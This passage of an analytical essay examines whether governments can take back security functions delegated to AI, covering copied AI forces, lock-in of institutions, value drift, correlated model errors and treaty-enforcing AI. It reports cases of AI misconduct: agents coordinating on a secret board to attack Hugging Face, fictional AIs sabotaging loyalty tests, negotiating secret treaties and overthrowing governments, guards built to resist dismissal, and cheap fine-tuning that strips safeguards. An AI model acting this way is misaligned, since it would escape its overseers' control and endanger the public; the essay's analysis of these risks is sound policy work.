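It also matters who can change the rules afterwards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Later models may be better protected, but a government with a copy of a model and good engineers has far more resources than those researchers had. It can also buy from another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

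Forethought expects some safeguards to survive because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. But terms that exist only on paper, as Anthropic's did, restrain only a government that respects contracts and courts, and the safeguard is mainly needed against governments that don't.

Forethought's stronger point is that many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so a safeguard that takes months of visible work to remove could deter them, even if it would not stop a determined plotter. Forethought also suggests splitting command so that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Some orders would need approval from several senior officials and possibly a judge. This would give the parliament in the earlier example a way to stop the general, but it would slow decisions in war.

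### Getting the check back

People who could no longer count on soldiers to refuse orders would still have elections, courts and strikes for a while. A welfare recipient's lawsuit helped end Australia's Robodebt scheme because the government obeyed judges. If a ruler ignored a court, enforcing its judgment would mean overcoming his own forces, which would be the strongest in the country. Strikes would lose their effect as AI took over the strikers' work. The fourth premise is therefore most convincing when automation has spread well beyond the army.

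Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking the role of AI in courts and security forces. They also suggest limits on what AI may decide, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures, and research into how whole societies of people and AI can keep serving human interests. They expect the limits to work mainly as stopgaps, because limits sacrifice some of the benefits of AI. Companies will therefore try to evade them, and countries that adopt them may lose ground to others. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the loss of human influence.

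That admission does not prove that the loss would be permanent. Past rulers with dependable guards still lost power when the guards quarrelled. The Abbasid caliphate recovered somewhat after 870, when the caliph's brother, al-Muwaffaq, worked closely with one faction of the Turkish officers. Commanders with their own interests can split, and a weaker party can bargain with one side. AI-operated forces could also split if they came from several suppliers and had several commanders, but a force under a single command might never do so. A ruler's death has also often reopened the question of who commands the guard, though AI systems might keep following the dead ruler's instructions.

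Citizens would thus have the best chance of restoring the check while control of the machines was still divided and people still did some of the work. They would have to act before they had experienced the danger, when the new forces might have caused no harm and protected them well.

### Loyalty that can change overnight

The caliphs already had soldiers with no local ties, the mamluks, but they could not choose what those soldiers would care about ten years later, or change it once the soldiers cared about the wrong things. Training a mamluk took years. In 1989, the Chinese government needed two weeks to assemble units that would carry out its orders. Every soldier had his own family and opinions, so a ruler had to win soldiers over or replace them one at a time.

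Engineers set the loyalty of an AI-operated force through training, instructions and the list of people whose orders the system accepts. Whoever controls the updates can change that loyalty in every unit at once. A force that would have refused an order to fire on a crowd could obey the same order the next day. The public might not notice the change, because no commanders would have resigned and no new troops would have arrived.

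Citizens could benefit from the same property. A parliament could prohibit armed drones from firing on unarmed people, and engineers could install the rule on every drone in the country overnight. No army has achieved such uniform restraint by instructing its soldiers. But the next government could remove the rule just as quickly, so a country that wanted it to last would have to decide who may install updates and whose consent they need.

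## Security forces that can be copied

The units of an AI-operated force run copies of the same software, so engineers can change the loyalty of the whole force overnight. Copying also affects how quickly the force grows, how it recovers from losses and how it fails. Some of these effects help a government take back a security function, and others help whoever wants to prevent that.

### What copying changes

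A security force made up of software copies can grow as fast as someone supplies machines to run it. The hypothetical border service would need nearly 17 years to train enough officers to replace its gates, but it can install the gate software at a new airport in an afternoon once the cameras are in place. The government might be tempted to start checking everyone who leaves the country as well as everyone who arrives, which would double the work officers had to take over. Rapid growth therefore makes it harder to return to human operation. But copying software makes it easier to replace the supplier, because a rival company can run every gate in the country without hiring thousands of people.

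When an army loses a pilot, it loses years of training, which the Taliban exploited by assassinating Afghan pilots. Shooting down an AI-guided drone destroys only the aircraft, because its replacement has the same skills. The owner can also scrap unreliable units without losing skills, which makes it easier to dismiss part of the force. The force is harder for rebels or foreign armies to remove, because they must destroy machines faster than factories replace them.

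Human forces also change as their members retire and die, so a new government can stop recruiting to a regiment it distrusts and wait for it to shrink. A government cannot count on outlasting an AI force in this way, because software can be kept running or copied indefinitely. But an AI system becomes less useful if nobody updates it as enemies adapt, and supply contracts expire, so a government still has occasions to reconsider using it.

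Because copies behave alike, testing one reveals a lot about the rest, but they can also all fail to obey at once. If 10,000 drones each had a separate 0.3% chance of ignoring a stop order, about 30 would carry on. If the failures came from something all the copies shared, such as the wording of the order, there would be a 99.7% chance that every drone stopped and a 0.3% chance that none did. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a government's remaining forces could probably deal with 30 stray drones and not with 10,000. Agents can also act together by communicating. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), which covers METR's findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents found one another on a secret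 message board and roughly 700 of them joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

When units are identical copies, a fault in one is a reason to distrust them all. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, regulators around the world grounded the entire fleet of nearly 400 aircraft in March 2019, and the American regulator kept it grounded for 20 months. Airlines coped because they had other aircraft. A state whose air defence ran on a single AI model would have to choose between using a system it knew to be faulty and having no air defence.

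Simultaneous updates help whoever controls them. The holder of the signing key can disarm the whole force in one step, which a ruler could not do with human guards. Anyone else who wants to stop the force is worse off, because the holder can repair a weakness in every unit as soon as somebody exploits it. A faulty update can also affect every unit at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released one that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days.

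Finally, an owner can keep the original software and restore it later, which makes withdrawal less risky. If a ministry replaces an airport's automated gates with human officers for a month and the queues become intolerable, it can switch the gates back on. A ministry that has dismissed its human officers cannot restore them in the same way. However, a dismissed general or supplier who has kept a copy of the software could restore a force that the government thought it had abolished, if they can find machines to run it on.

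### Institutions that could last for millions of years

AI guards that never die and can always be restored from a backup might keep an institution in place far longer than any human army could. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

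By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It need not be superhuman, and they accept that stable institutions might become feasible only some time after its invention. They claim that such institutions would be possible if somebody invested in them, but say little about how likely that is. They also use "lock-in" more broadly than economists do. For them, a feature of the long-term future is locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen sharply, regardless of how hard it would be to change.

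Their argument begins with how an institution could preserve its goals. Nobody can ask the drafters of an old constitution what they would have thought about drones. An AI system that had discussed the institution's purpose at length with its founders could answer such questions, and the institution could store that system exactly. To guard against data corruption, it would keep several copies and use the value that most of them share for each digit. If each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. Keeping the copies on different continents would also protect the system against a local disaster.

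The institution must then carry out its goals. Governments today delegate to people who have wishes of their own, whereas AGI could do all the work an institution needs to survive. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, but they expect a dominant institution to face an easier version of the problem. It could manage with systems of human ability, whose values would only have to resemble those of the founders. Because it could ban faster competitors, it could also use slow and expensive methods to make the systems safe. It could test copies in simulated crises and examine their internal computations, which it cannot do with human generals. If nobody solves even this easier problem, they think misaligned AI would probably rule the world, so human politics would not continue as before in that case either.

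Disruption from outside is the remaining danger. The paper assumes that the institution has uncontested economic and military dominance, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It could then build loyal AI systems that outnumber people, and assign one to watch each person if necessary. If an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption blocked out the sun, the institution could survive by using nuclear power or stored energy.

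Such an institution would escape most of what has brought governments down. No foreign state would exist to invade it. AI systems would not age, so no successor with different ideas would take over. New technology would no longer shift power to people with other values, either because society had invented everything important or because the institution was too far ahead for an invention to matter. Soldiers could not join a coup, and a rebellion without them would be too weak to win.

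Of these sources of instability, ageing probably matters less than soldiers who can change sides. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing did not exist, so most dictators evidently fall for other reasons. A single country could also stop relying on such soldiers without any world government.

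### A constitution enforced by copies

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, turns this argument into a procedure. He imagines a dominant power, which could be a country, a company or an alliance, that wants to make a constitution permanent. It would take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
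2. Give it the power to enforce the constitution. The AGI could run the country itself, or every military and police system could obey the constitution, consult the AGI when the text is unclear, and stop anyone from building armed AI that is not loyal to it.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can destroy it with one attack.
4. Reload the original from time to time, and have it check that the systems doing the daily work have kept their goals as they learned.

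MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two of the American founders, to interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

The second step matters most for a government that wants to dismiss its guards. A later parliament might have the money and a willing supplier for a replacement force, but the existing force would treat the replacement as a breach of the constitution and prevent its construction. The general in the earlier example, who held the only key to the country's drones, could at least die or change his mind, whereas this force would refuse dismissal because its founders designed it to.

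MacAskill also imagines that Stalin had been able to copy his own mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Everyone in the regime would then have had the same aim. But the copies might not have cooperated, and there might have been many purges. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human brain could come into conflict, since each would care about its own happiness.

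MacAskill thinks individual states could lock in their own constitutions without dominating the world. He also thinks two states could build AI forces bound to enforce a treaty between them, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to know what they would do. Lock-in could also start out temporary. A government that secured its power for 10 years could use that time to secure it for another 20, and then for 40.

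In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a Forethought summary of his paper, MacAskill says he is "not very confident" that such events will occur, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth influencing. The technology needed to reliably carry out his first step does not exist.

### Would the guards keep their goals?

A guard system would soon become useless if it never learned anything, but learning may change its goals, which researchers call value drift. Suppose a system must protect a country's constitution, and its operators correct it whenever it overlooks a threat. After ten years of corrections, it might treat harsh criticism of the government as an early sign of violence, although nobody gave it that rule.

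Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies that depend on copying. The institution could frequently reset systems to a tested state so that they have little time to change. Copies that have learned less could supervise those that have learned more. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original and ask for its judgement.

The original would need a briefing on what had happened since its creation, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence its verdict. To address this, Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing many copies differently and letting them compare their conclusions. This would expose a slanted briefing, but it would work less well if every briefing drew on the same police reports, because all the copies could then reach the same wrong conclusion.

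A majority vote among the copies has a similar limit. It removes drift that is effectively random, since copies that have changed in different directions outvote one another. If the same experience pushes every copy the same way, they will all vote for the same wrong answer. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes a related problem in software testing, where two AI agents running the same model may keep some of their shared errors even if neither can see the other's work, because they have the same training data and habits of inference. How much separation helps is an open empirical question.

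Testing could also miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it met an input its testers could not produce, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody can yet solve. The institution could put a system under supervision whenever such an input appeared, or look for disloyal intentions in its internal computations. The second remedy depends on how well people or other AI systems learn to interpret those computations.

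As a last resort, an institution could forbid its systems to consider troubling arguments, or stop technological and philosophical progress altogether. This might well preserve its goals, but only a state without serious rivals could safely do it.

Finnveden and colleagues consider their claims about storing goals and preventing disruption "solid", but are less certain that AI systems would adopt the intended goals and keep them. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any unwanted internal drift. They are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a stagnant society would be enough to achieve it. They think a society could probably remain stable for a trillion years unless it encountered aliens, and that anyone should give this at least a 20% chance.

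### When every guard fails together

The majority rule protects stored data because disks fail independently of one another. Guards that are copies of one another are prone to correlated failure, in which many units fail at once because they share the same design, training or update.

Suppose 100 guards watch a warehouse, and each has a 1% chance of missing an intruder on a given night. If they fail independently, the chance that they all miss him is 0.01^100, or 10^-200, which is effectively zero. If they are identical copies, they can all fail for the same reason, such as a jacket whose pattern confuses their cameras. The chance that they all miss him can then be as high as 1%, or about three or four nights a year.

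In both cases, an average of one guard in 100 fails each night. But at least one of the independent guards fails on 63% of nights, while the copies all work on 99 nights out of 100. A government that judged its guards by how often anything went wrong would prefer the copies, and might not notice the risk of them all failing together until it happened.

Instead of waiting for that night, an intruder can capture or buy one copy and try thousands of disguises on it in private. A disguise that fools this copy will work against all 100 guards. If the guards were independent, he would need one that fooled each of them.

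Human guards are not fully independent either, since they attend the same academy and all see badly in fog. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for such partial dependence, which builds on work by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee in the 1980s. He applies it to AI that writes software and AI that checks it, but it works for any two checks:

Chance that both fail = (average failure rate of A × average failure rate of B) + covariance

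The covariance measures how far the same cases are difficult for both checks. Suppose one in ten smugglers' lorries has a well-hidden compartment, and each of two border checks misses half of those lorries and none of the others. Each check then misses 5% of smugglers' lorries.

| How the two checks are related | Lorries that pass both |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | 5% × 5% = 0.25% |
| Both find the same lorries difficult | 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5% |
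| They are identical copies looking at the same image | 5% |

The shared difficulty adds a covariance of 2.25 percentage points, so ten times as many lorries get through as would if the two checks were independent. If the checkers are identical copies, the second catches nothing that the first missed.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A government could try to avoid correlated failure by buying its guards from several companies. Whether this works depends on how differently their models fail.

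An experiment with missile-defence software suggests that having programs written separately protects against shared failures less than one might hope. In a study published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding tools in 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language. They ran the 48 programs that passed an entry test on a million random cases.

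Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many had made the same geometry mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Faulty programs from different tools often failed on exactly the same cases, as happened in 87 of 158 pairs.

Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in threes, which reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. The worst trio still failed 419 times, because at least two of its members were wrong on the same cases. Voting therefore protects well against one bad guard but poorly against a mistake that most guards share. The study used a single, partly ambiguous specification, so programs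 written for other tasks may share mistakes more or less often.

Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, which is a problem for any plan to have one advanced model supervise another. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82,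 where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. Some of the answers may have leaked into the training data, which could distort the result.

How similar the models appear depends on what they are compared with. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used, but accounted for some questions being harder than others. Much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and for some pairs of models it reversed. Yet the same method found almost no similarity among a group of OpenAI models until the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues conclude that similarity is hardest to measure where it is strongest. If every model in a sample has the same weakness, the method counts the questions that expose it as difficult and does not detect that the models share a fault.

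All the guards miss the attacker under either explanation, but a government should care which is right because the remedies differ. If the models fail together because of how companies train them, a guard trained differently would help. If the task is too hard for all of them, buying from a fourth company would waste money, and a radar or a locked door might do more good. For similar reasons, Ghanem recommends checks that work on another principle, such as mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, although these cover only certain kinds of fault.

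### One mistake at every counter

Shared errors also affect enforcement. Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that each decision-maker can have good reason to adopt a shared scoring rule, even though society may do worse than it would with independent, less consistent judges. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) measured how often systems with common components reject the same people.

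Kim and colleagues simulated this with job applications. Twenty firms each chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen interviewees at random. Some of the applicants who got no interview were presumably unsuited to the job, so the gap doesn't measure how many were wrongly rejected.

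If a country's border, tax and welfare agencies used similar models and one agency wrongly suspected someone, the others probably would too. In the past, such errors sometimes came to light because an official reached a different conclusion. Once those officials are gone, the agencies' agreement can look like confirmation, and the government has less reason to think it should take back any functions from the AI systems.

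### Chips, electricity and rivals

An AI-operated force needs chips and electricity, and somebody else may control both. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could produce the energy and materials an institution needs, so people could not harm it just by refusing to work. This conclusion follows from their assumptions about AGI and dominance, but it does not describe a medium-sized country today, which has to import advanced chips. Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, and the United States restricts which countries may buy them.

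They also estimate what constant surveillance would cost. In 2022, eight powerful chips with roughly the computing capacity of a human brain, or more, could be rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, one AI watcher costs $87,600 a year, and a country of 10 million people would pay $876 billion a year to assign one to each person. The world then had enough chips to run at most a few million such systems. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the annual bill to under $9 billion, which many governments could afford.

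If a foreign government stopped selling chips, it would slow the growth of an AI security force but not disable it, since existing chips can run for years. Cutting off the electricity would disable the force immediately, but someone would have to get past the guards to do it. If people still run the power stations, they could refuse to supply a force that had turned on the public.

Rivals are a more serious objection to the idea that an institution could last for millions of years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other states defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues largely set this problem aside by assuming that the institution is dominant. Their main uncertainty about such an institution's security is cyberattack, because a single hack might cause worldwide damage in a centralised system but not in a divided one. MacAskill thinks rival states could also coexist indefinitely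 if defence became much easier than attack, but he notes that past advantages for defenders, such as castles, did not last. A reader of his summary asked whether AI institutions with conflicting values would compete and evolve much as living things do. If they did, founders could not be sure their values would survive, because that would depend on which institutions fought best.

This does little to help a government that wants to dismiss its AI guards. Foreign rivals may one day destroy a particular force, but until then they give the government a reason to keep it. Rivals also make it dangerous to stop improving the guards' abilities in order to keep the guards' goals from changing.

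### Replacing one copied force with another

Copying may also weaken the guards' position. A caliph who wanted to remove his Turkish officers needed another army of equal strength, which took years to raise, and the officers could see him raising it. A government with 10,000 drones might load a rival company's software onto all of them in a few days. The old supplier could then no longer threaten to leave the country defenceless.

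No government has replaced an armed force in this way. The nearest precedent is the Pentagon's change from Claude to other models. Copying the models was quick, but the change took seven months because staff had to certify the replacements and rebuild their tools. The drones would also have to accept foreign software, and a manufacturer can build them to run only programs it has signed.

More fundamentally, replacement works only if the old force allows it. A company that has lost a contract usually cannot prevent its replacement, but the guards in MacAskill's second step would have orders to prevent theirs and would be the strongest force in the country. Rapid replacement therefore protects a government much better against a greedy supplier than against guards whose founders or commander never meant them to leave.

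The new force may also have the old one's faults, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If a government replaces its drones because they mistake ambulances for military vehicles, it should test the new ones on pictures of ambulances before signing a contract.

A state that can quickly replace one AI system with another still depends on AI to perform the function. If it buys from three American companies, it can bargain by threatening to switch between them, but it cannot credibly threaten to do without AI, and a single US export ban could cut off all three suppliers.

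## Making delegation irrevocable on purpose

A state may also deliberately give up its power to take back functions it has given to AI systems. The freedom to change its mind is usually an advantage, but it makes the state's promises and threats less believable. Sometimes the added credibility is worth more to the state than the freedom it gives up.

### Promises nobody can trust

The economist Thomas Schelling set out this argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his examples is a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises not to, but once he is free he will have no reason to keep his word. Schelling suggested that the victim could give up some of his future freedom to get out alive, by confessing to a crime of his own or committing one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then expose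 the victim if he went to the police.

Threats have the same problem. During the Cold War, the United States kept a few thousand troops in West Berlin, far too few to stop a Soviet attack. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that their purpose was to die if the Soviets invaded, because an American president could then hardly stay out of the war.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) applied this reasoning to the causes of war in *Rationalist explanations for war*. Because war is costly, there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer. He found two main reasons why rational states might still fight. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

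Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each, so each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war. Both would prefer an even split. But next year B will finish a new AI weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%. B will then expect 80 from war and can demand at least that much, leaving A with 20 or less. B can promise today to accept 50 next year, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. A therefore attacks now, although both would have been better off splitting the territory evenly.

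*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes this argument about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and warns of a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. The problem may extend to disputes over things states cannot divide, which Powell (2006) argues are also commitment problems. For example, two states could draw lots for a holy city if each trusted the other to accept the result.

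If B could hand its weapon to an AI system that would refuse to attack A whatever B later ordered, A would have no reason to strike first. This is the strongest argument for irrevocable delegation, but it holds only if A can check that the system would refuse.

### Central banks

Governments already bind themselves in a milder way when they let a central bank set interest rates. Before an election, a government may want to cut rates, which raises employment for a while but also raises prices. Firms and workers who expect this will raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets inflation without the extra jobs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this kind of problem in 1977. A promise of low inflation is easier to believe when ministers cannot instruct the central bank.

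Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997. Under the law that followed, the Treasury can overrule the Bank by order in extreme economic circumstances, but the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. Parliament can also repeal the law.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Adam Posen replied that independence may not be the cause, since a country with a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation is likely to have both an independent central bank and low inflation. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and inflation passed 80% in 2022. Energy prices rose everywhere that year, but Turkey's inflation was far higher than most countries'.

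A promise can therefore be believable even if a legislature can break it, as long as breaking it is slow, public and damaging to the state. Savers can see a government attack its central bank and move their money. A rival might have no such warning if a state took back control of its weapons from an AI system overnight. Central bankers are also easy to remove from office because they have no troops.

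### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders feared that an American nuclear strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand in the West, was meant to ensure that the country could still strike back, according to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* dates its entry into service to 1985.

Senior officials or commanders would switch the system on in a crisis. Beudot and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* together describe what would happen next:

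1. Sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack, such as ground tremors, flashes and sudden air pressure.
2. If they find signs of one, the system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff's war room.
3. If it can, and there are no further signs of attack for a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour, it assumes that the leaders are alive and shuts down.
4. If the line is dead, it gives the authority to launch to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
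5. If the people on duty decide to fire, command missiles fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, even if the crews of those missiles are dead.

Perimeter thus automated the detection of an attack, the conclusion that the leaders were dead and the transfer of their authority, but people decided whether to switch it on and whether to fire. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. No outsider has inspected Perimeter, and most of the public account comes from a few Soviet veterans, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems.

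The officers in the bunker would have had a real choice but little information. In September 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Perimeter's crew could also have doubted their sensors, but they would have lost contact with anyone who could tell them more. IEEE Spectrum notes that the person in charge might have been a 25-year-old junior officer.

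Perimeter could not deter the United States in the way Schelling described, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. Yarynich later said the system was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If they knew retaliation was certain even after their deaths, they could wait for proof of an attack instead of launching on a doubtful warning. A commitment can therefore make a state more cautious even if its enemy does not know about it.

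The leaders could leave Perimeter off while they lived, and would lose control of it only in the situation they had built it for. An AI system that permanently enforced a treaty would go much further, because it would hold power every day over functioning governments that might want that power back.

### An AI that enforces a treaty

The most detailed description of such a system is fictional. In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the United States and China replace their rival superintelligences with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1. In one of the scenario's two endings, Consensus-1's first duty is to enforce the treaty, and this duty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it. Factories make chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI, and the two countries install them in stages so that both finish at about the same time.

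AI 2027 explains why neither country would need to trust the other while they replaced their chips. Suppose each has 100 units of computing power and has replaced 30% of its chips. A country that broke the treaty would control only 70 units, against its rival's 100 and the 30 of its own that already enforced the treaty. Hiding a data centre would also be risky, because the country's own treaty-bound systems would search for it.

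This protection is weaker at first if one country is much stronger. A country with 200 units against another's 100 would still have the advantage until it had replaced a quarter of its chips. At that point it would control 150 units and face another 150, made up of the 50 it had replaced and the other country's 100. One remedy, which AI 2027 mentions, is to replace the most important chips first.

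The design works only if engineers know how to make a superintelligence follow a treaty, which is impossible today according to the scenario, and if each country can confirm that the other has really made the change. In both endings, at least one government gets an enforcer that serves a different agreement from the one it thought it had made. In the ending with the treaty-bound chips, the American AI is loyal but the Chinese one is not. The two AIs negotiate a secret treaty behind the public one, and the Chinese AI later helps to overthrow China's government. In the other ending, both AIs are disloyal and build Consensus-1 to serve themselves, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

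Both endings show that monitoring the chips would not be enough, because inspectors could have confirmed that every chip ran Consensus-1 without knowing whom it served. The endings are fictional, so they are not evidence of how likely such a betrayal is.

### What each side could check

In the scenario, the Americans also suspect that China's AI is disloyal and offer a set of tests, which the Chinese run in their own data centres. The AI passes, but American diplomats ask whether it sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security in those data centres. China has no good answer, because it has delegated the protection of its computers to the system it needs to examine. Lie detectors would not settle the matter either, since China would not trust American ones and its own AI might have tampered with Chinese ones.

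Current verification proposals mostly address the simpler question of what countries do with their chips. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty, lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to check the declarations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, also covers ways for two parties to verify hardware and code together. Such methods might prove that two countries run identical copies of a program, but they would not prove that the program lacks a secret loyalty.

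Experts disagree about whether even the simpler checks are ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspecting whole laboratories would already make a slowdown in AI development enforceable, and that only political will is missing. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises a plan that would cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power, noting that many of the necessary systems do not exist by the plan's own assessment. Inspectors enforcing a slowdown would look for large training runs, which use a lot of electricity. Verifying an AI enforcer's goals is much harder, so it is a long way off if the simpler checks are still in dispute.

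The plan Friedman criticises is *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the team that also wrote *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* included a treaty AI in its scenario but never recommended one. *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe one of its aims as "keeping the whole thing reversible". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want much less. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they argue that the two countries' talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without arms-control negotiations.

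A treaty can also work with an enforcer that the parties can dismiss together, as long as neither can dismiss it alone. European governments can end the European Central Bank's independence, but only by changing a treaty, which requires all of them to agree. Two states could similarly build an enforcer that stands down if both order it to. This would let them correct a mistake they both recognised without letting either cheat. It would protect a weak state less well than an enforcer nobody could dismiss, because a stronger state could bully it into giving the order.

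### Policing to prevent a catastrophe

A treaty enforcer restrains governments, but *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers what it would take to restrain individuals if a new technology let almost anyone destroy a city. The hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless states can police and cooperate far better than they do now. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that this is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

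Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that is at least 8,000. If each could destroy a city and police stopped 99.9% of them, the rest would still destroy at least eight cities. Police could not rely on deterrence and would have to catch such people while they were preparing.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what each person is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, covering everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output. The human-level AI watchers that Finnveden and colleagues priced would have cost more than 600 times as much per person, but Bostrom's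 system only has to recognise suspicious acts.

False alarms would be a serious problem. If the system wrongly identified one innocent person in 10,000 as a plotter, it would accuse about 800,000 innocent people while catching 8,000 plotters, a ratio of 100 to 1. Bostrom thinks the public might accept jailing people at that ratio after several cities had been destroyed, but few people would accept it before any attack.

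But waiting for an attack may be too late, because building the system would take years and the world might have only days between the publication of a dangerous discovery and its first use. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby. He admits that this would make oppression more likely, and quotes a warning that such an architecture would be "difficult to dismantle" and too powerful a tool in the wrong hands. If nobody ever found a defence against the technology, a country could not safely switch the system off even for a week. Other countries would also object, because that country's citizens could attack them.

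To work, the system would have to catch nearly every plotter in every country. Governments would need to verify that their neighbours' systems were running, and citizens would need to verify that officials used the system only against mass murder. Both would be hard, because a government that hid its abuses from its own people would have little reason to reveal them to foreign inspectors.

Bostrom deliberately gives no overall verdict. He notes that a world government could become a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology took hold in it, the government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The case for building the system depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true,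 which nobody has a good way to estimate.

### The value of waiting

The main economic argument against binding comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), in which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a government should develop a wild area. Because wilderness cannot be restored after it is built on, a government that expects to learn more about what the area is worth gains an extra benefit from waiting, since it can still build later. Economists call this benefit option value, and it exists even for a government that does not mind taking risks.

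Suppose a state is considering whether to give an AI system permanent authority to enforce a treaty. The result is worth 100 with a probability of 0.7. Otherwise it is worth −200, because the system enforces the treaty in a disastrous way. The expected value is:

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) = 10

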